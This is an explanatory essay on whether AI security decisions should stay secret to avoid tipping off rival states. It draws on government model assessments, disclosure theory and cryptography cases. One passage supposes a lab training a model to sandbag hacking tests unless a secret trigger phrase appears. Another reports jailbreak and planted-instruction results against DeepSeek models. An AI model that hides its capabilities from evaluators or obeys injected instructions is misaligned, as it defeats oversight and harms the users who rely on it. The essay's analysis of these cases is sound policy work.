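# The argument that AI security decisions must stay secret to avoid tipping off rivals

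## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

According to the tipping-off argument, officials should make decisions about the security of artificial intelligence (AI) in private and keep their reasons private too. Foreign governments can read whatever an official or a company tells the public about AI security, and some would use it against the country it came from. People who accept the argument apply it to assessments of foreign AI capabilities, plans to sabotage a foreign AI project, and weaknesses in the defences of AI laboratories at home.

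A rival here is a foreign state, or a developer or group acting for one, that would use disclosed information against the discloser. Tipping off a rival means giving it information that it did not have and can act on. Disclosing something the rival already knows or cannot use is not a tip-off, even if it is embarrassing.

### One decision, seen from two sides

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an "open-weight" language model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had to decide what the US government would tell people about it, and on what evidence.

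CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, rated the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI measured hacking ability partly with ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build an attack over many steps.

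If the rival is Z.ai and the Chinese state, they would learn little about GLM-5.2 from the document, since Z.ai built the model and can run ExploitBench on it at any time. They would learn more from the scores CAISI published for Mythos Preview and two other American models, which it tested in versions the public cannot use, with some safeguards switched off. A Chinese developer would struggle to make those measurements itself. It would also learn which kinds of attack the US government tests for.

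A citizen, or a company thinking of installing GLM-5.2, would learn much more. Z.ai had published no results of its own on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards, or whether outsiders can hijack it when it works as an agent. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on its own software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The citizen would also learn enough about CAISI's method to dispute the result.

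### Five layers of a decision

"The decision" about GLM-5.2 is really five things, and a reason for hiding one of them may be no reason for hiding the others.

| Layer | What it covers | In the GLM-5.2 case |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The standard for judging a model, and who applies it | Comparison with earlier US and Chinese models, with no stated threshold for "dangerous" |
| Decision | The verdict on one model | Strongest open-weight model at release, behind the best US models |
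| Reasons | Why the evidence supports the verdict | The model helps to build attacks when nobody states a malicious purpose |
| Evidence | Test results, documents, observations | 21% on ExploitBench; no refusals in ten attack-building tasks |
| Sources and methods | The people, devices and techniques behind the evidence | A copy of the weights on CAISI's own servers; private sets of test questions |

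CAISI made almost all of this public and withheld only a small part of its methods. Its HijackEval test checks whether an attacker can take over a model handling a user's e-mail and calendar. CAISI named the test, described how it works and published the results, but kept the test itself private. It did the same with a set of 30 malicious hacking requests. A developer who had the questions could train a model on them, and the next score would mean very little. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and never queried Z.ai's service, so Z.ai had no logs from which to reconstruct the questions.

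Evidence from spying is harder to separate from its source. If an employee of a foreign laboratory had passed on a document that four people had seen, quoting it would cast suspicion on those four. A government can still publish its conclusion without the evidence. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a Chinese government journal as cybersecurity risks to the country's critical infrastructure. Chen cited the models' capabilities and did not allege that anyone had used them against China. The ministry could give this warning and keep secret whatever else it knows about the models.

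A verdict can also go further than the evidence published with it. When CAISI released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had measured performance, cost and security. Advice about what a country should rely on needs reasons beyond those measurements, and readers can look for those reasons only if both the measurements and the verdict are public.

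Secrecy about the rule is more serious than secrecy about a verdict on one model, because outsiders who don't know the rule can't tell whether any verdict followed it. The law article *Secret Law* (2018) treats secret rules as a threat to democratic accountability, individual liberty and the separation of powers, while granting that secret law serves practical security purposes and that some instances are harmless. The question already arises for AI, since under Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, the process for deciding which models the government's testing scheme covers may be classified, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) noted.

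Intelligence agencies already separate these layers in surveillance. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on surveillance requests, and officials must review its significant opinions for release. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, written during the Biden administration, noted that the released opinions usually describe the surveillance, the agencies' breaches of the rules and the court's legal reasoning, with operational details sometimes redacted. It urged the same treatment for AI systems that agencies use in security work, with a public summary wherever redactions would make the text unreadable.

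### Who gets to know

Information disclosed to the public also reaches the rival. When it is disclosed to a narrower audience, the risk of it reaching the rival varies with the audience: the legislature, overseers with security clearances (inspectors general, judges, government lawyers), allied governments, or the companies whose models or security are at issue. An essay on the double "black box" of AI and national security, on the legal site Just Security, lists allies and technology companies among the possible checks on a government. They often have legal or political commitments not to reveal what they learn, and they have some leverage over the government because it needs their cooperation.

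Officials need to justify secrecy separately for each audience. Telling a cleared congressional committee is risky only to the extent that its members or staff might leak the information or foreign spies might get it from them. So showing that publishing a document would help Beijing is not enough to justify withholding it from Congress.

In practice one inquiry can serve several audiences at once. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued a joint report on Chinese AI models. They published five findings and their recommendations, and put other material into a classified annex. To get there they had taken classified briefings, held closed-door meetings with agencies, companies and academics, and collected records from firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash. Allies share assessments too. In July 2026 UK AISI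 and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the results of joint tests on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, days before the planned release of its weights. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's framework for testing frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at a given time. Policymakers and US allies were still waiting to see it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies need to see a rule before they can follow it, which explains why they saw the draft early but not why allies and policymakers had to wait.

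### Classification, and secrets that nobody knows about

Governments keep most of their secrets by classifying them, which means legally restricting the information to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. American officials grade classified information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage that disclosure could be expected to do to national security. The grading criteria do not include the harm that withholding the information could do. Companies protect their secrets mostly through contracts and trade-secret law, and a company's secret becomes classified only if a government classifies it.

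In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) bases his account of government secrecy on how many people know that a secret exists, which a label such as "Top Secret" does not show. A secret is shallow when members of the public know that officials are withholding a particular piece of information from them. It is deep when a small group of similarly placed officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something. Most secrets fall somewhere between the two, and Pozen places them by asking how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. The sorts of people matter because ten officials in one office are likely to share blind spots, while ten people spread across an agency, a court and a congressional committee are not. An earlier law article, *Secrecy and Separated Powers*, credits the terms "shallow" and "deep" largely to political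 science.

HijackEval is a shallow secret, since anyone can read that it exists and criticise CAISI for keeping it private. The White House testing framework is another. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project knew there were documents to ask for, so it could sue for them under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September 2026 it reached an agreement with the government. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but the public could still see that they were being withheld. With a deep secret, outsiders don't know there is anything to request. Unredacted's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) stressed this difficulty when explaining Pozen's work to people who file such requests.

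Companies have both shallow and deep secrets. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) described an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics competition and that the company would not release for months. That model was a shallow secret because the public knew it existed. A model that a laboratory trains, uses for its own research and never mentions would be a deep secret.

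Deep secrecy, which hides even the existence of a secret, protects better against a rival. A foreign intelligence service that hears of a classified annex knows there is something worth stealing, so an official worried about tipping off rivals has a reason to hide that the annex exists. But people who don't know about the annex can't object to it. One proposed remedy, called second-order publicity, is to let officials keep particular secrets while the rules on what they may keep secret stay public.

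### The five premises

The tipping-off argument is best applied to one item and one audience at a time, such as a particular set of test questions and the general public. It needs five premises to reach the conclusion that officials should withhold the item.

1. Disclosure would tell the rival something it does not know.
2. The rival could do harm with it.
3. Secrecy would in fact keep it from the rival.
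4. That harm exceeds what secrecy costs in error, abuse and entrenchment. (Entrenchment is a group's securing of its power so that others can no longer remove or correct it.)
5. No partial disclosure would keep most of the benefit at less risk.

If any premise is false for a given item, the tipping-off argument doesn't support keeping that item fully secret, though another reason, such as a person's privacy or a company's trade secrets, still might. If premise 1 is false, there is no tip-off. If premise 2 is false, the rival learns something but can't use it. If premise 3 is false, the rival finds out anyway, by spying or by running the tests itself, and secrecy keeps the information only from citizens. If premise 4 is false, secrecy prevents a real harm but causes a bigger one. If premise 5 is false, officials have grounds for blacking out some lines but not for withholding the whole document.

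An argument that needs several premises to hold at once is weaker than each premise looks alone. Suppose an official is 70% confident in each of the first three premises, and the premises are independent. The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. They are probably not independent, because a rival with good spies is more likely both to know already and to find out later, which raises the joint figure somewhat. If the harm is grave enough, even a one-in-three chance of preventing it may justify a great deal of secrecy. Premise 4 addresses whether it does.

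In the GLM-5.2 assessment, which premises hold depends on the information being disclosed. Premise 1 fails for the model's own score on a public test, because Z.ai can get that score itself. Premise 1 holds for the American models' scores with safeguards switched off, but premise 2 looks doubtful, because learning that Mythos Preview reaches 57% shows a Chinese developer how far behind it is without helping it catch up. Premises 1 and 2 both hold for the contents of HijackEval, since a developer could train on them. Premise 3 is also plausible for those contents as long as CAISI runs the test on its own machines. It would be much less plausible for a flaw in a laboratory's software that any competent attacker could find by looking.

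Premise 4 probably holds for HijackEval too, because citizens lose little by not reading the exact wording of some malicious e-mails. The premise is much harder to defend for a rule that covers every model the government tests. Premise 5 holds for the contents of HijackEval but fails for the test as a whole, because CAISI published the description and the scores, and this partial disclosure worked.

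### Who makes the argument and who resists it

In the United States, the pressure for secrecy has come mainly from the executive branch. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out its new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed that the instruction came amid fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That worry is closely related to the tipping-off argument but differs from it, because the person who misuses a model need not work for a rival state.

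The centre, renamed CAISSI by November, still published some research after the June direction. NIST lists assessments from that period of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and a successor, GLM-5.3. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), was therefore too broad when it described the centre by November as having stopped publishing its research. All the listed models are Chinese, which fits premise 1, because a Chinese developer has less to learn about its own model than about an American one. It fits equally well with a reluctance to publish awkward findings about American companies, and the list alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

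Outside government, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued for stricter secrecy around AI laboratories. The companies also have commercial reasons to stay silent.

The critics are a mixed group. Civil-liberties lawyers object to blanket secrecy about security uses of AI, and the Protect Democracy Project has gone to court. Free-market writers have objected too, including Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Fortune reported that smaller AI companies are also unhappy. A Semafor columnist compared the secret framework unfavourably with the open testing of medicines and cars, but suspected that the government did not yet have much to hide, in which case premise 1 would not yet apply to anything.

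Some people want both more openness and more secrecy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, asked the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of every advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release. In the same report, it called for a classified testing programme at the Department of Energy.

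## When disclosure helps a rival and when it does not

The first three premises of the tipping-off argument are that the rival lacks the information, could use it to do harm, and could not get it if it were kept secret. Cryptographers and, later, computer security specialists have argued over the same points since the nineteenth century, and most of them now trust secrecy much less than intelligence officials do.

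### Kerckhoffs's principle and security by obscurity

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La Cryptographie Militaire*. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. An army has to expect that the enemy will sooner or later capture a cipher machine or bribe a clerk. If only the key is secret, the army can change the key and keep using its machines, but if its messages were safe only because nobody knew how the machine worked, it has to replace every machine. The mathematician Claude Shannon later gave the same advice when he wrote that designers should assume the enemy knows the system.

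The principle allows secrets, but they should be small and easy to replace. CAISI's private test questions fit it fairly well, since CAISI can write new questions if the old ones leak and has published how the test works. Model weights fit it badly, because they are what the security measures protect, and a laboratory can't make a stolen copy useless by issuing new weights.

Security by obscurity means keeping a system safe by relying on attackers not knowing how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the idea is technically correct. If engineers build the best defences they can and then hide the design, an attacker has to work out the design first, which may well slow the attack.

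They give two reasons why the field turned against obscurity anyway. Engineers who rely on it come to feel safer than they are. Over decades, hidden systems have also tended to end up weaker, because outsiders who would have found the flaws never got to look and other designers never learned from the mistakes. Hiding a flaw does not remove it, so the next person who searches can still find it.

In computer security, the finder of a flaw usually tells those who can repair it first, and publishes once it is repaired or after a set time. This is called coordinated disclosure. Under the alternative, full disclosure, the finder tells everyone immediately. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared the two, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, and made attacks spread faster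 and reach more of the firms. But in a summary for an LSE blog, the researchers reported that the total number of attacks was about the same under both methods, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. So publication did tip off attackers, but it also seems to have hurried defenders. This is weaker evidence about states than about criminals, since a spy service using a flaw that nobody else knows of would often set off no alert.

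Hall and colleagues recommend several of these habits to people who build and regulate AI. Developers should write down what a system does and does not protect against. They should also invite outsiders to look for weaknesses and take the findings seriously. Where people can't avoid a technology or judge it themselves, as with banking software or automated decisions about them, institutions should make it trustworthy through public checks. None of this requires a developer to reveal every detail. Hall and colleagues also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that openness improves software only if people study the code and developers fix it promptly. Likewise, publishing an AI safety test will correct few mistakes if nobody outside the laboratory has the skill or computing power to check it.

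### When hiding works

The military tradition favors secrecy. "Loose lips sink ships" was sound advice in the Second World War, and hardly anyone in computer security would dispute it, even though their own field has a tradition of openness. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain how both traditions could be right. He sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

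| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: nobody much cares | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence: keep secret | Information sharing: tell the defenders, and try not to tell anyone else |

How much disclosure helps an attacker depends largely on how often the attacker can try. A hidden defence works best against the first attack. An ambush, for example, surprises one patrol, and after that the enemy knows about it. If attackers can probe a defence easily and repeatedly, and learn something each time, they soon find out what the defender was hiding. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms can all be probed this way, and Swire thought this was the main reason why hiding a defence works less well for computers than for armies.

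Dave Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that an attacker needs only one copy of a program and can run it as many times as the attack requires. Swire answered that this isn't so when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. Both situations arise with AI models. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can attack its safeguards in private for as long as they like. A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice a string of suspicious requests and close the account, so it gains more from hiding how its safeguards work.

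Swire's other condition concerns the defenders. A general knows who they are and can order them to change their defences, so there is no need to tell the public. Secrecy does more harm when the defenders are many strangers whom nobody can reach privately or give orders to. The companies thinking of installing GLM-5.2 are in that position, and CAISI could hardly have warned them without publishing. A plan to sabotage a foreign data centre is much closer to the military case, although a state that wants to deter a rival may have to reveal some of its means. Flaws in a laboratory's own defences mostly belong under information sharing, because people need the same facts to repair them as to exploit them.

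In a later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), Swire treated the security and competitive effects of disclosure as largely independent. An AI company may have a good commercial reason to hide something even when publishing it would not harm security, or would improve it. If the company then cites foreign spies to justify the secrecy, its commercial reason does not support premises 1 to 3.

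### A rough test, with numbers

Swire's model attaches no numbers to its factors and only ranks them as high or low, which is why Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called it "semi-mathematical". A simple numerical version is to disclose an item if

B > q × u × L

Here B is the gain from correction, meaning the value of the mistakes people would catch or avoid by knowing the item. The chance that the rival lacks the information is q, the chance that it would act on the information once it had it is u, and the loss if it did is L. Premise 1 is a claim about q, and premise 2 is about u and L.

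The following numbers are illustrative. Let L be 100, u be 0.5 and B be 30. If the chance that the rival lacks the information, q, is 30%, the expected loss from disclosure is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. This is less than B, so officials should publish. If q is 90%, the expected loss is 45, so they should keep the secret, even though the harm the rival could do is the same in both cases. The break-even point is q = 0.6.

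Much depends on an estimate of what the rival already knows, which outsiders usually can't check. Officials have a reason to withhold too much, because they are more likely to take the blame for a leak than for unnecessary secrecy that nobody could point out. There are signs of this in how much they classify. *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) quoted Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, as saying that classified information had "increased significantly over the last 50 years", whether properly or not.

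Under the formula, the case for secrecy is strongest when L, the possible loss, is very large. If L is 10,000, even a 5% chance that the rival lacks the information gives an expected loss of 250, which few gains from correction would outweigh. If the possible loss is really that large, officials should keep the secret. But anyone can make secrecy look justified by assuming a large enough L, so those who claim a catastrophic loss should explain, step by step, what the rival would do with the information and why it could not do the same without it.

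Premise 3 depends on how long the information must stay secret. Suppose a secret has a 15% chance of leaking each year. The chance that it is still secret after five years is 0.85^5, or about 44%. In the example with q at 0.9, secrecy seemed to prevent an expected loss of 45. If the rival could not use the information until the fifth year, secrecy would prevent a loss of only 0.44 × 45, or about 20. That is less than the B of 30, so publishing would be better. Over three months, the same secret has a 96% chance of lasting. Coordinated disclosure can work partly because the finder of a flaw needs to keep it secret only until the repair is ready.

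### HAWK and the weaknesses AI found in 2026

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST was considering it as a US standard, and it had come through two rounds of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Mythos Preview model found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack halved the scheme's effective key strength. For the smallest version, which the designers had offered as a practice target, the estimated work of recovering a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The full-sized versions remained impractical to break.

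Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28, 2026, with a technical paper and working code for the smallest version. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that they had confirmed the attack and concluded that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make the scheme uncompetitive. NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

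By the test above, this was an easy decision. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so a rival who read the paper had nothing to attack, and L was close to zero. The gain from correction was large, because NIST might otherwise have standardised a scheme with much less security than its designers claimed. Even q was probably low. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) mentions that a human reached similar results later the same week. Daan van Gent, one of the cryptographers whose work the attack built on, thought only one modest step had been missing.

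The effect of publication itself is less clear, because the designers had known about the attack for weeks and might have withdrawn HAWK after a private warning. A different attack on HAWK gives better evidence for openness. On June 25, four cryptographers published a paper arguing that an attacker could recover HAWK's secret key in polynomial time, which would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's result. The argument relied on four unproven assumptions, which the cryptographers said they had not yet tested. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen 2026) describes an attempt to build the attack with the help of AI models. A step that succeeded 17 times in 2,467 tries on a toy version never succeeded in 51 tries when the dimension doubled. Saarinen traced the fault to the fourth assumption and published the finding ten days after the original paper. If the four cryptographers had sent their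 claim only to a few officials, those officials might have dropped HAWK because of a faulty argument.

The HAWK case shows little about systems people already rely on. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. L could be very large here, and the repair requires moving much of the internet to newer "post-quantum" methods, which many organisations had expected to take years. The two companies aim to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

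In Swire's terms this is information sharing, since the facts would help both sides. But the defenders don't need all the facts, because a bank can follow the advice to change its cryptography without knowing how the attack works. The announcement still told rivals that there are weaknesses to find, that they lie in the mathematics rather than the programming, and that the post-quantum standards don't share them. The companies evidently thought that getting defenders to change sooner justified revealing this much. They also pointed out that laboratories outside America are doing research too. If a foreign laboratory may find the same weaknesses next year, q falls over time, and so does the value of secrecy.

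### Pieces that combine

The test so far has treated each item separately, but officials often reply that items harmless alone can be harmful in combination, which is known as the mosaic effect. For example, a government might want to hide the size of an AI training run. A planning application gives the area of a building, a power company's accounts show a new customer, and a job advertisement names the cooling system. A rival who combines these may be able to estimate the number of chips inside fairly closely.

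Language models could make it easier for rivals to infer secrets from released documents. Klein, a former chairman of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, argued that guessing the words under a black box in a redacted document is close to what these models already do. The surrounding sentences supply context, and the size of the box shows how long the missing text is. Rivals could train a model on stolen American documents, and would learn most from those they held in both redacted and full form. A model can also read far more documents than a small team of analysts, and newer models can be run on documents that seemed safe when they were released.

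Klein argued this from how the models work and did not report a test of it. The models have improved enormously since then, and the HAWK attack is a fair demonstration that they can combine published pieces into something harmful. Saarinen observed that the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's ingredients well, and Mythos Preview began with a long review of the literature. But a code-breaker can check the result by testing whether the key it produces signs messages. An analyst usually can't check a model's best guess at a blacked-out name, and a wrong guess may mislead a spy service for months. So AI very probably strengthens the mosaic effect, though perhaps less for intelligence secrets than for mathematical and technical ones.

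If a rival's model can work out a secret from what is already public, holding back one more document protects little. When officials use the mosaic argument loosely, it can justify withholding anything, since any fact might be the last missing piece. To support secrecy for a particular document, they need to say which other information it would combine with and what the rival would learn from the combination. Klein proposed that agencies use language models to try to extract the secrets from their own planned releases, which would help show what a rival could learn. Klein also suggested replacing blacked-out passages with short bracketed descriptions, as Canadian oversight bodies do, so that the length of the gap reveals nothing. But Klein thought it would be "deeply misguided" to cut transparency drastically, because the intelligence agencies' powers depend on public trust.

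### What a rival can learn from silence

In the best-known case of scientists keeping a secret from a rival, the physicist Leo Szilard acted without any government order. Before and early in the Second World War, he urged colleagues in the West not to publish results on nuclear fission that might help Germany build a bomb. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite a history of classification for the judgment that the most important paper the scientists withheld was probably one reporting a measurement that showed graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. All three premises seem to have held here: Germany lacked the result, could have used it, and didn't get it because the scientists kept quiet. We can still only guess how far a German reactor would have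 got with graphite.

The same silence led a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, to conclude that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission. He found none, and he noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, although it had recently been one of the liveliest subjects in physics. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start on a bomb too. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet intelligence already had reports of British work, but he had correctly inferred the American project using only published journals.

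Szilard and his colleagues kept the contents of their papers secret but revealed that they had something to hide, which turned what Pozen calls a deep secret into a shallow one. To keep it deep, they would have needed to fill the gap left by the missing papers, for instance by continuing to publish harmless papers on fission under the same names. An easier precaution is to withhold the same kind of information every time. CAISI can keep the HijackEval questions private without telling Z.ai anything about GLM-5.2, as long as it keeps them private for every model it tests.

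Withholding results can also mislead people. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic privately showed several outside cryptographers new results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) relayed that AI and security researchers spent days speculating about a "bombshell" in encryption before the results came out. The outside experts then reported in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against today's standards, the new attack needed vastly more computation than known attacks, which were already far out of reach. They advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. Anyone who had halted that move because of the rumours would have used the weaker systems for longer.

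### Secrets that reach the rival and miss the public

The US government took over the physicists' secrecy and extended it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project compartmentalised its staff, censored their letters and hid its budget, but Soviet intelligence still had sources inside it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, separately passed on information about its design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one.

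The War Department briefed a handful of congressional leaders on the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it needed their help to fund it. The rest of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Harry Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam that July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin already knew about it from his spies.

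Premise 3 was largely false for the Soviet Union, though the secrecy worked very well on people who might have questioned whether the project was wise. It also seems to have worked on Germany, the rival it was first meant for, whose leading physicists were astonished by the news of Hiroshima. The difference lay partly in how hard each rival tried and whom it could recruit. A fixed yearly leak rate like the 15% above is therefore too low for the most valuable secrets. A spy service puts its best people on whatever it most wants to know, so the secrets with the largest L are often the most likely to leak.

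## Assessments of rival AI

Governments want to know what a rival's AI can do and how soon it will do more. They can find out by spying, or by testing a model that anyone can download. Premise 1 tends to hold when they spy, because the rival usually doesn't know what they found, but it mostly fails when they test a public model.

### What a laboratory learns from reading about itself

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has trained a model it has not announced, and then obtains an American assessment of its work. It knows its own model better than any American does, so it would mainly learn what the Americans know. If the assessment describes the unannounced model, an employee has talked or someone has broken into a computer, and the laboratory can start looking for the leak. If the assessment covers only its public releases, the Americans probably don't know about the new model, and the laboratory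 can keep hiding it in the same way.

A rival laboratory that reads an assessment of its AI may also learn which deceptions work. It could train a model to do badly on hacking tests unless the request contains a secret phrase, then infer from a low score that the testers hadn't noticed. The laboratory would learn how much time officials in Washington think they have. If they expect it to need another year to finish its work and it needs only three months, it can hope to finish before they tighten controls on chip exports or try something more drastic.

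### Findings that give away their source

The usual compromise is to publish the finding and keep the sources and methods secret. Governments that also publish the evidence can lose valuable intelligence. In May 1927 the British government quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union switched to one-time pads, a cipher that nobody can break if it is used correctly, and for years afterwards British codebreakers could read almost none of its high-level diplomatic traffic.

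Sometimes a finding alone is enough to reveal its source. On June 7, 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the Chicago Tribune reported that the US Navy had known of Japan's plan in advance, and named Japanese ships. The article did not mention codebreaking, but the Navy could hardly have learned so much in any other way. Japan seems not to have noticed. The US government tried to prosecute, but the case collapsed when the Navy would not explain to a grand jury what harm the article could do.

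A published finding reveals more about its source when there are fewer ways to have learned it. News that a laboratory's training run failed in March, for example, could only have come from inside the laboratory. Publishing several findings can narrow the source further, which is known as the mosaic effect. If forty employees knew about the failed run and forty knew the date of the next release, but only three knew both, a government that publishes both puts those three under suspicion.

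Officials can much more easily publish findings about a rival's AI model without exposing a spy when anyone can download the model. If they say that it can write working attacks, they could have learned this by testing it, even if a spy reported it a month earlier. Officials who hold a secret report about a coming open-weight model can often wait for the release, test the model, and publish the same finding from the test. They can't do this with a model that the laboratory never releases.

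### Testing what anyone can download

For now, Chinese developers release a great deal. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, counted at least seven of them making highly capable open-weight systems. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI has published at least six. Three appeared after June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to pause.

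| Published | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind US models in performance, cost and security |
| December 12, 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at its release, but below older US models at hacking and programming |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best US models |
| July 17, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Level with US models released six months earlier overall, and four months earlier in hacking |
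| July 23, 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well below the best US models |
| September 17, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Best open-weight model at hacking so far |

For its first evaluation, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) through 19 tests. When the testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. As with GLM-5.2, customers could learn far more from these results than the developer could.

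CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking included political questions in several languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A reviewer who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship. Finding it required someone who could write the questions in Chinese, but no secret sources.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best example of how open testing can correct a developer's claims. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI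 had fixed its list of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to make sure it was running the model properly.

CAISI combines the tests by treating models like students who have sat many exams. It estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

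Outsiders can't repeat PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI's results. But the gap was just as wide on a hacking test that CAISI has made public, where GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%.

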